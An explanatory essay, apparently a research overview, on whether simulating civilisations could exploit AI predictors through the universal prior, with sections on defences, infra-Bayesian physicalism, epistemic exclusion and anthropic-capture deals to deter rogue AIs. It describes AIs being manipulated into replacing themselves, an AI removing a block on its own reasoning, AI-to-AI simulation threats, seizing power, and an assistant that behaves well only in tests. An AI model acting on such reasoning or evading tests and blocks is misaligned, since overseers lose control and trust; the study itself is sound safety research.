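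This could remove much of the advantage that agents get from choosing their targets, which Xu estimates at roughly 20 to 30 bits. The defence resembles randomising in a game between players with opposed interests.

It works only if the history is computationally hard to simulate for every civilisation that might be interested. Some may have enough computing power anyway. Civilisations favoured by different versions of the prior might also coordinate, so that whichever version the user chose, the civilisation it favoured would act for all of them.

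### Rival exploiters

Many civilisations might try to influence the same decision in different directions. If their efforts cancel out on average, none of them gains anything. They could work this out in advance and decide not to try.

They would cancel exactly only if the two sides had equal weight. Suppose three civilisations want different things and their programs are 100, 105 and 110 bits long. The second has 1/32 of the first one's weight and the third has 1/1,024, so the first has about 97% of the total. Xu adds that civilisations with different values may care about different decisions, so any given decision may have only one serious contender.

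Civilisations may also share some interests, in which case their influence adds up. Matolcsi, for example, thinks they share an interest in an AI that serves simulators' values. Dai argues that a target in this position would try to work out how the influences were distributed instead of assuming that they cancelled out.

#### Lotteries and agreements

If 100 civilisations have equal weight and want different things, each could use a lottery to act with 1% probability. Xu suggests this could give each a hundredth of the target's resources on average, which may be worthwhile if the resources are vast.

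With independent lotteries, the chance that exactly one civilisation acts is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%. The chance that none acts is similar, and the chance that two or more act is about 26%. A better scheme would pick exactly one winner each time, but the civilisations would need a shared source of randomness.

Any one of them could also cheat by acting every time. Xu expects them not to, because civilisations that reason the same way would realise that if one cheats, the others will too. They might even form coalitions that push for an agreed compromise.

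Wyeth doubts that this would be easy. The civilisations live in computable worlds and have no oracle to tell them what the others will do, so they face the mutual prediction problem again. A civilisation that can't predict its rivals can't know whether they are keeping to an agreement.

Coordination could also prevent the attack. A civilisation that might influence others through the prior may itself be a target, so if all civilisations reason alike, they might agree to leave each other alone. Xu describes another possibility, in which everyone distrusts the prior, so nobody uses it for decisions and nobody has a reason to influence it. Either arrangement fails if some users don't see the danger, because those users remain worth attacking.

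### What the simulating civilisation must be like

Wyeth lists many conditions for the attack to work. Adversaria must have simple laws, produce life early and have a great deal of usable computing power. Its inhabitants must care about other universes and may need to coordinate with rivals. Predictoria must be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators will have to run far more simulations to include it. Predictoria's inhabitants must also be able to reason about Adversaria, which they can presumably do only approximately.

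Xu points out that the malign prior argument needs only one sufficiently simple world that meets all these conditions, though a randomly chosen world may be unlikely to meet them. The trillion simulations in Dai's example would also make up for such worlds being quite rare. The conditions are a bigger problem for the argument if one of them is impossible to meet, or if every world that meets it takes hundreds of extra bits to describe.

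#### What an uneventful history shows

The reassurance that Wyeth sees in an uneventful history depends on when Predictoria expects an intervention.

Suppose again that simulators intervene at one of 1,000 equally likely decisions, and that Predictoria starts with odds of 999 to 1 that it is in a simulation. After 900 decisions without an intervention, the odds have fallen only to about 100 to 1. After 990 they are about 10 to 1, and after 999 they are about even.

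Predictoria's estimate of the danger at its next decision grows from 0.1% at the start to about 9% after 990 quiet decisions. It grows because only ten possible dates remain, even though Predictoria is by then less confident that it is simulated.

Wyeth's argument assumes a different pattern, in which interventions happen at moments that are simple to describe. Fewer than 2²⁰ (about a million) moments can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, so such moments must become rare over a long enough history. Suppose the chance of an intervention at the nth decision is 1/(n(n + 1)). After 999 quiet decisions, the odds of being simulated are again about even, but the chance of an intervention at the next decision is only about 0.05%.

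If simulators keep starting new simulations from Predictoria's latest history, as Dai suggests, an uneventful past is much less reassuring. It is also weak evidence about a decision unlike any before it, such as the Oracle's decision about the war.

### How much each objection rules out

Some of these objections rule out only a particular form of exploitation by prediction or simulation, and others only make such exploitation less likely or more resource-intensive.

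| Objection | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|
| Each side predicts the other | Defeats exploitation between equally good predictors in games like matching pennies | Weakens the argument if the target tries to be unpredictable |
| Agents can't compute the prior | Doesn't apply | Defeats exact calculation by ordinary programs, but not approximate influence |
| A world can't catch up with its own simulation | Doesn't apply | Defeats plans that need a complete self-simulation |
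| Simulation is expensive | Weakens the argument | Weakens the argument |
| Predictors penalise slow programs | Doesn't apply | Defeats attacks that need more running time than a strict limit allows, and weakens others |
| The choice of prior is hard to predict | Doesn't apply | Weakens the argument |
| Rivals cancel each other out | Weakens the argument if rivals compete for the target | Weakens the argument unless one side dominates or they coordinate |
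| The simulators must meet many conditions | Doesn't apply | Weakens the argument |
| Nothing has happened so far | Doesn't apply | Weakens the argument, more so over time |

Most of the objections apply only when the exploiter has no contact with its target, and in that case it also can't correct its mistakes. A negotiator whose offer fails can revise its model of the buyer before making another offer. A civilisation trying to influence a distant predictor never sees the result, so its model has to be good enough from the start.

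## Must the target respond as the exploiter wants?

A distant exploiter gains nothing unless the real target, the one in base reality, does what the exploiter wants. This is true even if the exploiter can predict and simulate the target well and the target is almost certain it is in one of the exploiter's simulations. The Oracle in Matolcsi's story complied because people had asked it only for a forecast. A target that chooses its own actions has more ways to resist.

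### Probability and stakes

A target can weigh each possibility by its stakes, as Matolcsi recommends. The decision about the war determines who controls large parts of the universe if the humans are in base reality, but only what happens on a few computers if they are in a simulation that takes little compute.

Suppose the target is 99.9% sure that it is simulated, but its choice matters a million times as much in base reality. If the stakes in a simulation are 1, doing what the simulators want has an expected gain of about 1 (0.999 × 1) and an expected loss of 1,000 (0.001 × 1,000,000). The target should therefore act as if it were in base reality unless it is more than about 99.9999% sure that it is simulated.

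Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to everyday choices. While writing the post, Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance of being in a short simulation that would end when the writing did, perhaps after a message of thanks appeared in the sky. But Matolcsi would have turned down a $100 bet on seeing that message, because the winnings would be worthless in a world that was about to end.

An exploiter could try to make its simulations matter more by running more of them, since the target's choice determines what happens in all of them. But if what happens in a simulation matters in proportion to the resources it uses, all the simulations together can't matter more than the resources the exploiter uses to run them. An exploiter that hopes to win a million star systems has no reason to use more than that on simulations, so base reality still matters more.

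This defence works only for a target that cares about the size of the consequences. A target that cares only about itself has about as much to lose in a simulation as outside one, so a 99.9% chance of being simulated gives it enough reason to do what the exploiter wants. Matolcsi admits having no good answer for selfish agents.

Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, goes further and doubts that "How likely is it that I am simulated?" has a clear answer. The post uses the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget each waking. If she bets on heads every time she wakes, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails, she breaks even on average, because after tails she loses twice. Those odds correspond to a probability of one third for heads.

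If the prize is chocolate, the fair odds depend on what she values. She may think that eating the same chocolate twice, and forgetting it both times, is worth no more than eating it once. If so, a lottery that she wins with probability p at each waking gives her something of value with probability ½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²). When p is about 0.38, this equals the ½ chance she gets by betting on heads. Similarly, the odds at which a target should bet on being simulated depend on whether it cares about each of its copies separately. Matolcsi therefore prefers to ask what a target should do, and mostly acts as if outside a simulation.

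Large stakes help less against an exploiter whose advantage comes from short descriptions. In an interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy suggested that a simulation hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter than the true one. That would make it about 10³⁰ times as likely, and stakes a million times larger would offset only about 20 of the 100 bits.

A commenter on Matolcsi's 2024 post argued that an agent can't escape a bad prior by replacing probabilities with expected values, because it needs a prior over possible worlds to calculate expected consequences. Matolcsi replied that simulators can change an agent's beliefs about where it is even if its prior over worlds is correct, and that using expected values protects it against this. An agent that learns it may be in a tiny simulation can care very little about that case. The reply doesn't address what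 an agent should do if its prior over worlds is bad.

### Rewards outside the simulation

The simulators might offer a reward in their own universe, which could be much larger than the simulation. Suppose again that the target is 99.9% sure it is simulated and would give up 1,000,000 by complying in base reality. If every simulated target that complies gets a reward worth R, complying is better once 0.999R exceeds the expected loss of 1,000, which requires R to be above about 1,001. So a reward worth about a thousandth of what the target would give up seems to be enough.

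However, the exploiter has to give that reward to every simulated copy. If the target is 99.9% sure that it is simulated because there are 999 copies for each real agent, the rewards total 999 × 1,001, or about 1,000,000, which is as much as the target gives up. The total is higher if the target doubts that the exploiter exists. Suppose the target has a credence of 0.001 in an exploiter that runs a million copies, and weights worlds by the number of copies in them. This target is also about 99.9% sure that it is simulated, but to persuade it, the exploiter would have to give each copy about 1,000, or a billion in total.

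An exploiter might still reward the target if the target controlled something the exploiter valued far more than the target did. Kosoy describes two agents in separate universes. One likes apples but lives where bananas grow best, and the reverse is true of the other. If each cares about fruit in both universes, both gain when each grows what the other likes. By the working definition, neither has exploited the other. Matolcsi takes the same view of simulators that offer a good enough reward, and thinks a target should let such an offer influence it.

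Matolcsi also points out that the target might be in the base reality of a large universe that contains simulators, where a mistake would matter even more.

But the simulators could promise a reward so large that it outweighs any stakes. One commenter compared this to a stranger who asks for $5 and promises infinite resources outside the simulation. An agent that took such offers seriously would soon have nothing left. To avoid this, a target must either limit how much it cares about any reward or reduce its confidence in a promise at least as fast as the promised reward grows. For example, if it thinks a promise of 10¹² has a one-in-a-billion chance of being kept, the promise is worth 1,000 to it. If it becomes ten times less confident with each tenfold increase in the reward, larger promises are still worth only 1,000.

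### Refusing simulators

In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy calls the study of which universes contain intelligent life and what their inhabitants want "metacosmology". Kosoy writes that anyone who learned much about it would "need to precommit not to accept blackmail from potential simulators." As with ordinary threats, an exploiter has no reason to simulate a target that it knows will refuse.

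Suppose that an exploiter will run 999 simulations of a target if it predicts that the target will comply, and none if it predicts refusal. The target loses 100 if it complies in base reality, loses 10 if it refuses in a simulation, and otherwise loses nothing. If the target takes it as given that the 999 simulations exist, its expected loss is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 from complying and 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 from refusing, so it complies.

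But the number of simulations depends on what the target's program does. If the program refuses, there are no simulations and the real target loses nothing, whereas if it complies, the real target loses 100. Seen this way, refusing is better.

To reason in the second way, the target needs what philosophers call a logical counterfactual, an account of what would be true if a computation had a particular output, even if it actually has a different one. The account must let the target consider both refusing and complying without contradiction, although its program will do only one of them. It must apply the supposed output wherever someone runs or predicts the program, including in the exploiter's forecast, even though nothing the target does can cause that forecast. It must also leave unrelated facts unchanged. If supposing a refusal also changed how severely the exploiter punishes people,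 comparing refusal with compliance would be useless.

Refusal may not stop the simulations if the exploiter can't tell one target from another. The exploiter in the earlier example expected to gain 5,000 star systems from its simulations. If it could influence only one in a hundred of the targets it can't tell apart, it would still expect to gain 50. It might well simulate all of them, so refusing would protect only what a target had in base reality, and the target could still be in a simulation and suffer there.

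A more serious objection is that no decision rule can protect an agent that has false beliefs about its situation. An agent that refuses to give in to threats can still end up doing what an exploiter wants if the exploiter controls the information it relies on.

In Kosoy's example, simulators get an AI to predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a certain new program, and something horrible if it doesn't. The AI replaces itself and the wonderful event never comes, but by then the new program is in control and serves the simulators. Filan adds that simulators could make an AI predict that leaving a certain course would bring disaster. The AI would then never leave it, and so never discover that the prediction was false.

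In both cases the AI's model can represent the outcome as an ordinary consequence of its action. A policy of refusing threats doesn't help, because the AI sees no one making a threat. Weighing the stakes may not help either, because the AI uses the same model to estimate them. These defences are more useful to an agent like the Oracle, which works out explicitly who might be simulating it and why. Such an agent could recognise the attempt to influence it and decide to ignore it.

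In the discussion under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano suggested that the agent choose actions by their effects on things it values anywhere in the world, and use the prior only to find out how its decisions are connected with those effects. Malign hypotheses might still dominate its predictions of what it will observe, but Christiano thought they wouldn't dominate what it cares about. If the agent instead defined its values through its own observations, for example by learning them from one person's behaviour, it would be vulnerable again.

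### Finding oneself in the world

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to correct the model itself by changing what a hypothesis describes. They published it in late 2021, and Kosoy explained it to Filan in 2022.

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses predict its own inputs, so some absurd hypotheses look simple to it. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that the usual laws of physics hold, except that one of the constants of nature changes when every pixel is black. For a Cartesian agent, this is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, because "every pixel is black" is a short description of its input. Describing the same condition in terms of particles would take an enormous number of bits, and no physicist would take the hypothesis seriously.

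A physicalist hypothesis describes the world from outside, including the physical world, the outputs of computer programs, and how the two are connected. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the described world where that code is running. If the code is running somewhere with a certain input, the agent would see that input.

The agent uses logical counterfactuals to tell whether a program is running. Suppose it wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines that its program, given a red room as input, raises its left hand, and then imagines it raising its right hand instead. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the program must be running somewhere with a red room as its input, so the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one.

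The agent therefore doesn't need a bridge rule to pick out its own inputs, and simulators gain nothing by offering a shorter one. In the earlier example based on Kosoy's Holy One, the true hypothesis was longer than the simulation hypothesis only because it needed many bits to pick out the Holy One. Without those bits, the true hypothesis is shorter, because the simulation hypothesis still has to describe the simulators' universe.

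The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with worlds too complicated for the agent to model fully, such as one containing someone who simulates the agent. The agent keeps a set of possible probabilities for each event, rather than a single one, and chooses the action with the best worst case. Suppose a gamble pays 10 and its chance of success is somewhere between 30% and 60%. Its expected value is 3 in the worst case, so the agent prefers a guaranteed 4. An agent that averaged the two probabilities would value the gamble at 4.5 and take it.

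This approach also gives counterfactuals a definite meaning. To suppose that a program outputs 0, the agent keeps only the members of its set that assign zero probability to every other output.

Physicalism would weaken anthropic capture in another way, because the agent doesn't count its copies. Kosoy asks whether two servers running the same program in one room are two copies, and whether a single computer that does every calculation twice to catch errors also counts as two. There seems to be no clear place to draw the line, so in the theory it matters only whether a program is running with a given input. A million identical simulations of the target would have no more weight than one.

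Very short simulations would have little influence too. The agent takes no responsibility for what its program does if someone starts it with false memories of a past in which it never ran. Kosoy and Appel needed this rule so that the agent could trust and learn from its memory. The rule also means that an exploiter couldn't influence the agent by simulating only the moment of an important decision. The exploiter would have to run the program through everything the agent remembers.

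#### What is still unproved

Kosoy told Filan that the article did not prove any loss bounds, which are guaranteed limits on how much worse an agent does than one that knew from the start what kind of world it was in. Kosoy hopes to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, which was still a conjecture in 2022. If they did, an AI couldn't conclude that it was in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, concluded the opposite.

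The theory also implies, strangely, that the agent can want a program to run but can't want a program not to run, because it can never be certain that a program isn't running somewhere at a level of detail it hasn't discovered, and it always plans for the worst case. It would therefore ignore a simulator's threat to run a program containing someone's suffering, but it would also have no wish to prevent that suffering. Kosoy calls this the most controversial part of the theory and doesn't claim to understand it well.

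Some simulation hypotheses could still be convincing. In the discussion with Christiano under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy imagines finding that simulators would favour worlds in which a constant of nature has exactly the value we measure, a value that nothing else explains. This would be evidence for people as well as for the AI, and Kosoy thinks it could then be rational to reason about the simulators.

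A Cartesian AI might also discover physicalism by itself, as one of its hypotheses. Kosoy fears this could make things worse, because such a hypothesis would behave like an agent whose goal is to be the one the AI believes.

It is also unclear whether developers could build physicalism into a learning system. A commenter in the same discussion doubted that programmers would have precise control over which hypotheses an AI considers. Kosoy replied that the code programmers write works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so they do have some control. This control is easier to see when someone writes the learning rule for this purpose than when they train a large neural network whose hypotheses nobody has listed.

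### Concrete attachments and abstract arguments

The commenter also objected that people don't reason like the Holy One, who decides to serve the simulators out of a wish to help whoever did the summoning. A person in that position would come to value several things, such as helping the wizard who is asking, helping "my summoner" and repairing the world. Normally these call for the same action. If they conflicted, the crying wizard would usually matter more than an abstract idea about who had really done the summoning. The commenter was confident that no argument about distant simulators could ever motivate someone to stab family members.

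Kosoy replied that it might be, for someone sure enough of the argument. Suppose you were highly confident that you were in a simulation, that your family would go to heaven if you stabbed them, and that all of you would go to hell if you didn't. Stabbing them would feel wrong, but it would be for their own good, as when a surgeon cuts someone open. And people do act against their ordinary inclinations because they believe gods will reward or punish them.

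The commenter couldn't imagine being more than 95% confident in any such argument, because there would always be some doubt about whether this was a sensible way to think. The commenter added that people who do strange things for religious reasons usually have more direct motives, such as hearing a voice or wanting to fit in. Kosoy thought the doubt only reflected how little anyone knows about metacosmology.

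Both sides relied on intuitions about people, and neither had evidence about AI systems. The objection shows that an agent can accept an argument without being motivated by it, if it learned its goals from concrete examples. But an exploiter needs only some AIs that have abstract goals like the Holy One's, or some whose developers told them to serve whoever is really giving the instructions.

The commenter wanted a stronger safeguard for AI than the attachments people happen to have. An AI could notice when a plan seems good in one way and terrible in another, and then look for a different plan or stop and ask a person. Kosoy compared this to a confidence threshold, which stops an AI from acting when its plausible hypotheses disagree, and doubted that anyone could set the threshold correctly.

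Suppose the AI goes ahead with a plan if the hypotheses that count against it have less than 0.1% of the total weight. If the simulation hypothesis is 20 bits shorter than the true hypothesis, the true one has only about a millionth of the weight, so the AI goes ahead even if the true hypothesis counts against the plan. With a threshold of one in ten million, the true hypothesis could block the plan. But so could any other hypothesis with that much weight, and almost every plan would have some far-fetched hypothesis against it.

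Christiano thought such methods could work only if the true hypothesis was within about 30 bits of the malign ones, or odds of about a billion to one. Kosoy expected physicalism to bring the true hypothesis within that range, but Christiano doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough on its own.

The commenter then proposed making the AI dislike rebuilding its whole picture of the world on the basis of arguments about who and where it is. If it were drawn towards such thinking, for instance as a step in some other task, it would stop and ask for guidance. Kosoy could imagine training an AI this way but said it wouldn't be trivial.

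### Keeping simulators out of an AI's reasoning

Arbital suggests a simpler rule for the first advanced AIs: if they are built for limited tasks, they should not think about aliens at all. No known task of that kind requires thinking about distant superintelligences, so an AI could avoid the subject without becoming less useful.

But a capable AI has reasons to be interested in advanced civilisations. The article's example is the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have found no sign of aliens in such a large and old universe. An AI trying to explain what astronomers see would naturally ask what advanced civilisations do and where they might be.

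Arbital's *Epistemic exclusion* describes the general problem of building an AI that doesn't model some part of reality, or models it only crudely. According to the article, nobody had investigated how to make this restriction last if the AI could change itself. One obstacle is that most facts are connected with many others. Suppose an AI must predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. To forecast your electricity bill, it might in effect model a freezer there by adding a quantity that rises and falls exactly as the freezer's power use would.

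Avoiding mathematical knowledge is no easier. The article gives the example of a good mathematician trying never to learn whether 333 is prime. The mathematician would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 100 + 10 + 1 and forget a common divisibility test whenever 333 appeared.

A partial exclusion may be enough in practice. An AI that designs medicines could have a rough idea that life may exist elsewhere without working out what an alien civilisation would want from it. It needs neither complete ignorance of the excluded subject nor the best possible predictions about everything else.

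*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that an AI blocked from thinking about distant superintelligences could come to see the block as a threat. It imagines an AI with good goals that wants to serve its human creators. The AI reads a novel about hackers who never find out whether their opponent is human, and wonders whether its own creators are who they appear to be. Then it notices that its thoughts stop whenever it tries to consider distant superintelligences. It may guess that people put the block there to protect it. But an alien mind that had already taken control of it might have done the same, and the AI can't rule this out without thinking about the forbidden subject. It removes the block because it wants to be loyal to people.

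The post describes only one scenario, and its author acknowledges obvious objections to generalising from it. For example, an AI that trusted its creators' explanation of the block might leave it alone. But the scenario doesn't require the AI to have bad goals, so giving it good goals wouldn't make the exclusion safe.

In the comments on Arbital's article about probable environments, Christiano called it futile to try to keep sophisticated AI systems from considering scenarios that people can imagine. He was more optimistic about simple ways of making such thoughts harmless. The article itself suggests safeguards that would raise an alarm when an AI began to imagine how a distant superintelligence might influence it. Such an alarm would have to recognise the thought, not prevent it, but it would have to do so even if the AI reached the thought through a question about astronomy or a novel.

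Kosoy considered giving the AI an "atheist prior", which would exclude simulation hypotheses altogether. People would need to know a good deal of metacosmology to identify those hypotheses, and Kosoy expects this to be very difficult in practice.

An exclusion might still be useful for a short time. The post about limited superintelligences calls such blocks metastable, meaning that they hold until something disturbs them. It describes an AI with one narrow job, such as producing two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. The block would last long enough if the AI finished and shut down before it began to wonder about the gap in its thinking.

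## Could people use the same method on AI systems?

People who prevent an AI from considering that it might be simulated also give up a possible way to influence it. If humanity might one day be able to run very convincing simulations, people could promise now to simulate dangerous AIs and reward those that leave humans alone. An AI that had escaped human control might then spare people because it suspected it was in one of those simulations.

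This plan uses the same steps as the attack on the Oracle, with people as the simulators, so it is a useful test of the argument. Anyone who thinks the plan is hopeless needs a reason to believe that distant aliens would do better.

### From threats to payment

Rolf Nelson made the earliest known proposal of this kind on a mailing list in 2007. Suppose that in 2040 people will build either a friendly AI or a rogue one. The rogue's only goal is to calculate some number to 400 decimal places, and it would turn the Earth into computer hardware to do so. Nelson proposed to promise publicly that, if the friendly AI came first, Nelson would ask it to build a copy of the rogue and show the copy everything the rogue would have seen. Nelson would switch the copy off if it set out to destroy humanity, but let it finish its calculation if it spared humanity. A real rogue would have read about the promise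 and couldn't be sure that it wasn't the copy.

On a blog whose entries include *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson calculated how strongly a rogue AI would have to suspect that it was a simulated copy before it would spare people. In the example, an AI that takes over without regard for people gets a reward of 1 if it is real and 0 if it is the copy. If it takes over but lets people run their own lives, it gets 0.999 either way. Sparing people is therefore better if the AI thinks its chance of being the copy is above 0.001. If the AI's prior gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, the simulation hypothesis could be almost 10 bits longer than the true one and still deter it.

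Nelson thought the plan had only a small chance of working. An AI might destroy the world before it thought about simulations, or its programmers might have built in the assumption that its world is real. Critics added that a rogue AI, before it learned anything about the outside world, could make itself ignore threats, which would make threatening it pointless.

Nelson also suggested an "Open Promise" that leaves the terms blank. People would promise that, once they had a safe advanced AI, they would ask it which promise would have helped most. They would also promise to keep that promise if it took no more than about a hundred-thousandth of their resources.

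Bostrom discussed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it anthropic capture. The EA Forum's *Capability control method* groups it with other incentives that restrict what an AI does, not with methods that change its goals. According to *A testable framework for AI alignment* (Habdank, 2026), Bostrom's example is an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals. Nelson's rogue fits this description because it can finish its calculation without harming anyone.

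*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible might ignore simulators even if it thought they probably existed, because it could achieve so much more if they didn't exist. To influence such an AI, people would have to offer it something outside the simulation.

### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024) proposed such an offer in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity builds an AI that shares its values, and later settles much of the universe, it runs many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. When an AI seizes power in one of these simulations, the simulators watch what it does.

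To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it 10 planets. An AI that harms people gets, at best, a computer to run on.

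An AI that only wants to make paperclips gives up 1 planet by sparing people in base reality, and gains 10 by sparing them in such a simulation. If s is the probability that the AI is in one, sparing people is better when 10s > 1 − s, or s is above 1/11 (about 9%). Matolcsi calls the figure of 10 made up. Humanity could increase the reward or run more simulations if it later concluded that its own success had been unlikely.

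The total could still be a tiny share of humanity's future resources, and Matolcsi mentions a billionth. If the reachable universe contained 10²² planets, a billionth would be 10¹³ planets. An AI that weighted each possible world by its probability should then spare people as long as civilisations like ours had more than about a one in 10¹³ chance of success.

Sparing people might also delay the AI's expansion into space, because it couldn't turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would make the AI lose at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach, and thinks enough people alive today would want to contribute to give the AI a ten-millionth in return. That would again be ten times what the AI gave up.

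Matolcsi would ask for more from an AI that cared only about its own survival. If it handed power to a successor that served humanity and protected the old AI, the simulators would guarantee the old AI's survival. If it only spared people, they would give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it did neither, at most 25%.

The AI must believe that descendants of a civilisation like ours are among its most likely simulators and that they would keep the promise. Commenters doubted that they would keep it, because people today can't bind their descendants. One compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. The AI also doesn't need to be certain that the promise will be kept. If a simulated AI that spares people has only a 50% chance of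 getting its 10 planets, the probability of simulation has to be above 1/6 instead of 1/11.

*Achilles Heels* also raises the problem that an AI may gradually stop believing in simulators that never intervene. Matolcsi's plan allows for this, because by then the AI would already have changed its code.

An AI that accepted these terms would expect to gain, so by the working definition nobody would have exploited it. Despite the title, Matolcsi doesn't think the plan involves a trick. People in worlds where things go well give up resources to save people in worlds where they don't. But the plan might not save everyone. An AI racing to seize power might use weapons of mass destruction, because winning the race would matter more to it than losing part of its reward.

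### Who could pay, and whom?

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, had already criticised such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which argues against the idea that an AI would have game-theoretic reasons to leave humanity a few stars. In an exchange under Matolcsi's post, Soares argued that the survivors probably wouldn't have enough resources to save the others.

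The argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps dividing into branches and each branch has a weight. Humanity's fate may already be almost fixed by facts that nobody knows yet, such as how hard it is to make an AI safe, so someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival needn't think that it survives in 20% of branches. If survival required 75 fair quantum coin tosses to come out right, the surviving branches would have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight, or one part in 4 × 10²². An AI that valued matter in proportion to that weight would barely be willing to trade one star for everything the survivors owned.

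Civilisations that split off from ours earlier might have done better. But the earlier they split off, the more failed civilisations they would have to consider saving, and the less reason they would have to choose ours.

Matolcsi and another commenter replied that small accidents must have more influence than this. Suppose Soares's career lasts 20 years, or about 1,000 working weeks, and lowers the risk of disaster by one in 10 billion. Losing one week to illness then raises the risk by about one in 10 trillion, which is about 4 billion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵, and a few chance events can make someone ill for a week. If chance had so little effect on the outcome, they argued, Soares's work could hardly matter either.

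Soares answered that 75 tosses was only the point at which the survivors run out of money, and that safety work is worth doing for worlds whose fate is still open. Soares guessed that if today's world is doomed, saving it would still take more than 75 changed tosses, but was not sure.

Soares also argued that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to make offers to, because they could imagine far more failed civilisations than had ever existed. He compared this to gas that has spread through a box from one corner. It is easy to make up a plausible arrangement of the gas, but almost impossible to guess one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, the survivors might make offers to countless plausible AIs without reaching any that existed.

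Matolcsi answered that a simulated AI doesn't have to match a real one, as long as neither can tell which it is. If half of all civilisations succeed and each of these simulates two that fail, two-thirds of the AIs that seize power are in simulations. Each AI knows a great deal about its own world, but this doesn't help it tell whether that world is real unless it knows which details are typical of real worlds.

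The two began to arrange a judged bet on this question, but Soares conceded before they had settled the terms and called the argument about whom to pay "straightforwardly incorrect". The survivors could, for example, wait until a species within their reach was about to launch a dangerous AI and make the offer to that AI. Another commenter thought Soares had conceded too much, arguing that most worlds simulators could invent would look artificial, so an AI in an ordinary-looking world would have evidence that its world was real.

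Soares still thinks that the simulations add nothing. The survivors could reveal themselves, buy the makers from the AI for one star, and add a second as a gift, instead of hiding and giving the AI two stars if it leaves one to its makers. The buyers might also be aliens with their own reasons for wanting humans, so Soares expects any rescue to be weird rather than nice. Matolcsi agrees that the number of simulations wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner, but doubts that the first AI to seize power will be one. A million simulations that each give 10 planets would give no more in total than a single simulation that gives 10 million, and they might persuade an AI that counts copies as well as one that reasons ideally.

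Much of the remaining disagreement is about price, which depends on how often civilisations like ours succeed. Nobody knows how often that is.

### Unkind simulators

A simulator could also reward an AI for killing people. Aliens might be looking for an AI to use as a weapon, or humanity's descendants might enjoy watching ruthless AIs compete. If unkind simulators are as likely as kind ones and offer equally large rewards, their incentives cancel out, and the AI should do whatever it would have done without them. Many people make a similar objection to Pascal's Wager, the argument for believing in God because the possible reward is infinite.

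The two sides would have to be almost perfectly balanced, though. Suppose an AI is 90% sure that it is in a simulation, and every simulator pays 10 planets for the behaviour it wants. If a share k of the simulators are kind, the AI's average gain from sparing people instead of killing them is

0.9 × 10 × (k − (1 − k)) − 0.1 = 18k − 9.1 planets,

where the 0.1 is the 10% chance of losing a planet in base reality. This is positive when k is above about 50.6%. Even a slight majority of kind simulators would therefore be enough to save people. But a slight majority of unkind ones could persuade an AI to kill people it would otherwise have spared.

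Matolcsi expects kind simulators to offer more than an AI that wants only paperclips would. Some people would give up many planets to save one with people on it. The paperclip AI would lose out if it gave another AI more than one planet in exchange for turning one more planet into paperclips.

One commenter objected that "two can play this game". A rogue AI that had won could simulate its own past many times and let its simulated copies do as they liked, so its younger self would see little reason to please humans. If humanity had only a one in 1,000 chance of winning, rogue AIs would have 999 times as many resources to use on average. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take far more resources than the simulations, and that a rogue AI would have to offer more than people who care far more about the Earth than it does.

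Believing in simulators doesn't by itself make an agent kinder. Habdank cites Robin Hanson's argument that people who suspect they are simulated have reason to be more selfish, plan less for the future and be entertaining to watch. The effect therefore depends on why the agent thinks somebody built the simulation.

Advanced civilisations might also agree with one another. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests that they could come to share norms because they develop in similar ways, or because each chooses its actions by modelling the others. Their influence would then add up instead of cancelling out. But those norms might not favour humanity, and Bostrom warns against insisting that human norms prevail at all costs.

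The Oracle expected most simulators to side with the aliens, whereas Matolcsi's plan requires an AI to expect that its simulators are humanity's descendants. Both expectations could be right, because different simulators may be interested in different decisions. But in either case the AI has to guess who is simulating it, and people can't check the guess.

An AI that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation is also easier for others to threaten. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a rogue AI that tells an AI assistant it plans to simulate millions of copies of the assistant in its present situation and punish those that disobey. The paper gives this as one reason incentives alone can't provide a strong case that an AI is safe. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* raises a related concern about AIs that mainly want to earn rewards or stay in use. Satisfying them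 often takes few resources, so outsiders might be able to influence them from a distance, without breaking into the developer's systems.

### Tests as simulations

Developers already put AI systems in artificial situations to see how they behave. In 2007, Nelson connected this kind of testing with deterrence. If an AI can't imagine that its world is artificial, people can test it to learn what it would do. If it takes that possibility seriously, a promise to simulate it may deter it. For an AI somewhere in between, both methods might work, or neither might.

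In August 2025, Kovařík and colleagues calculated how much tests can show in a simple case. A company runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests and, if it never writes insecure code in them, uses it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning here that it wants to write insecure code in real use.

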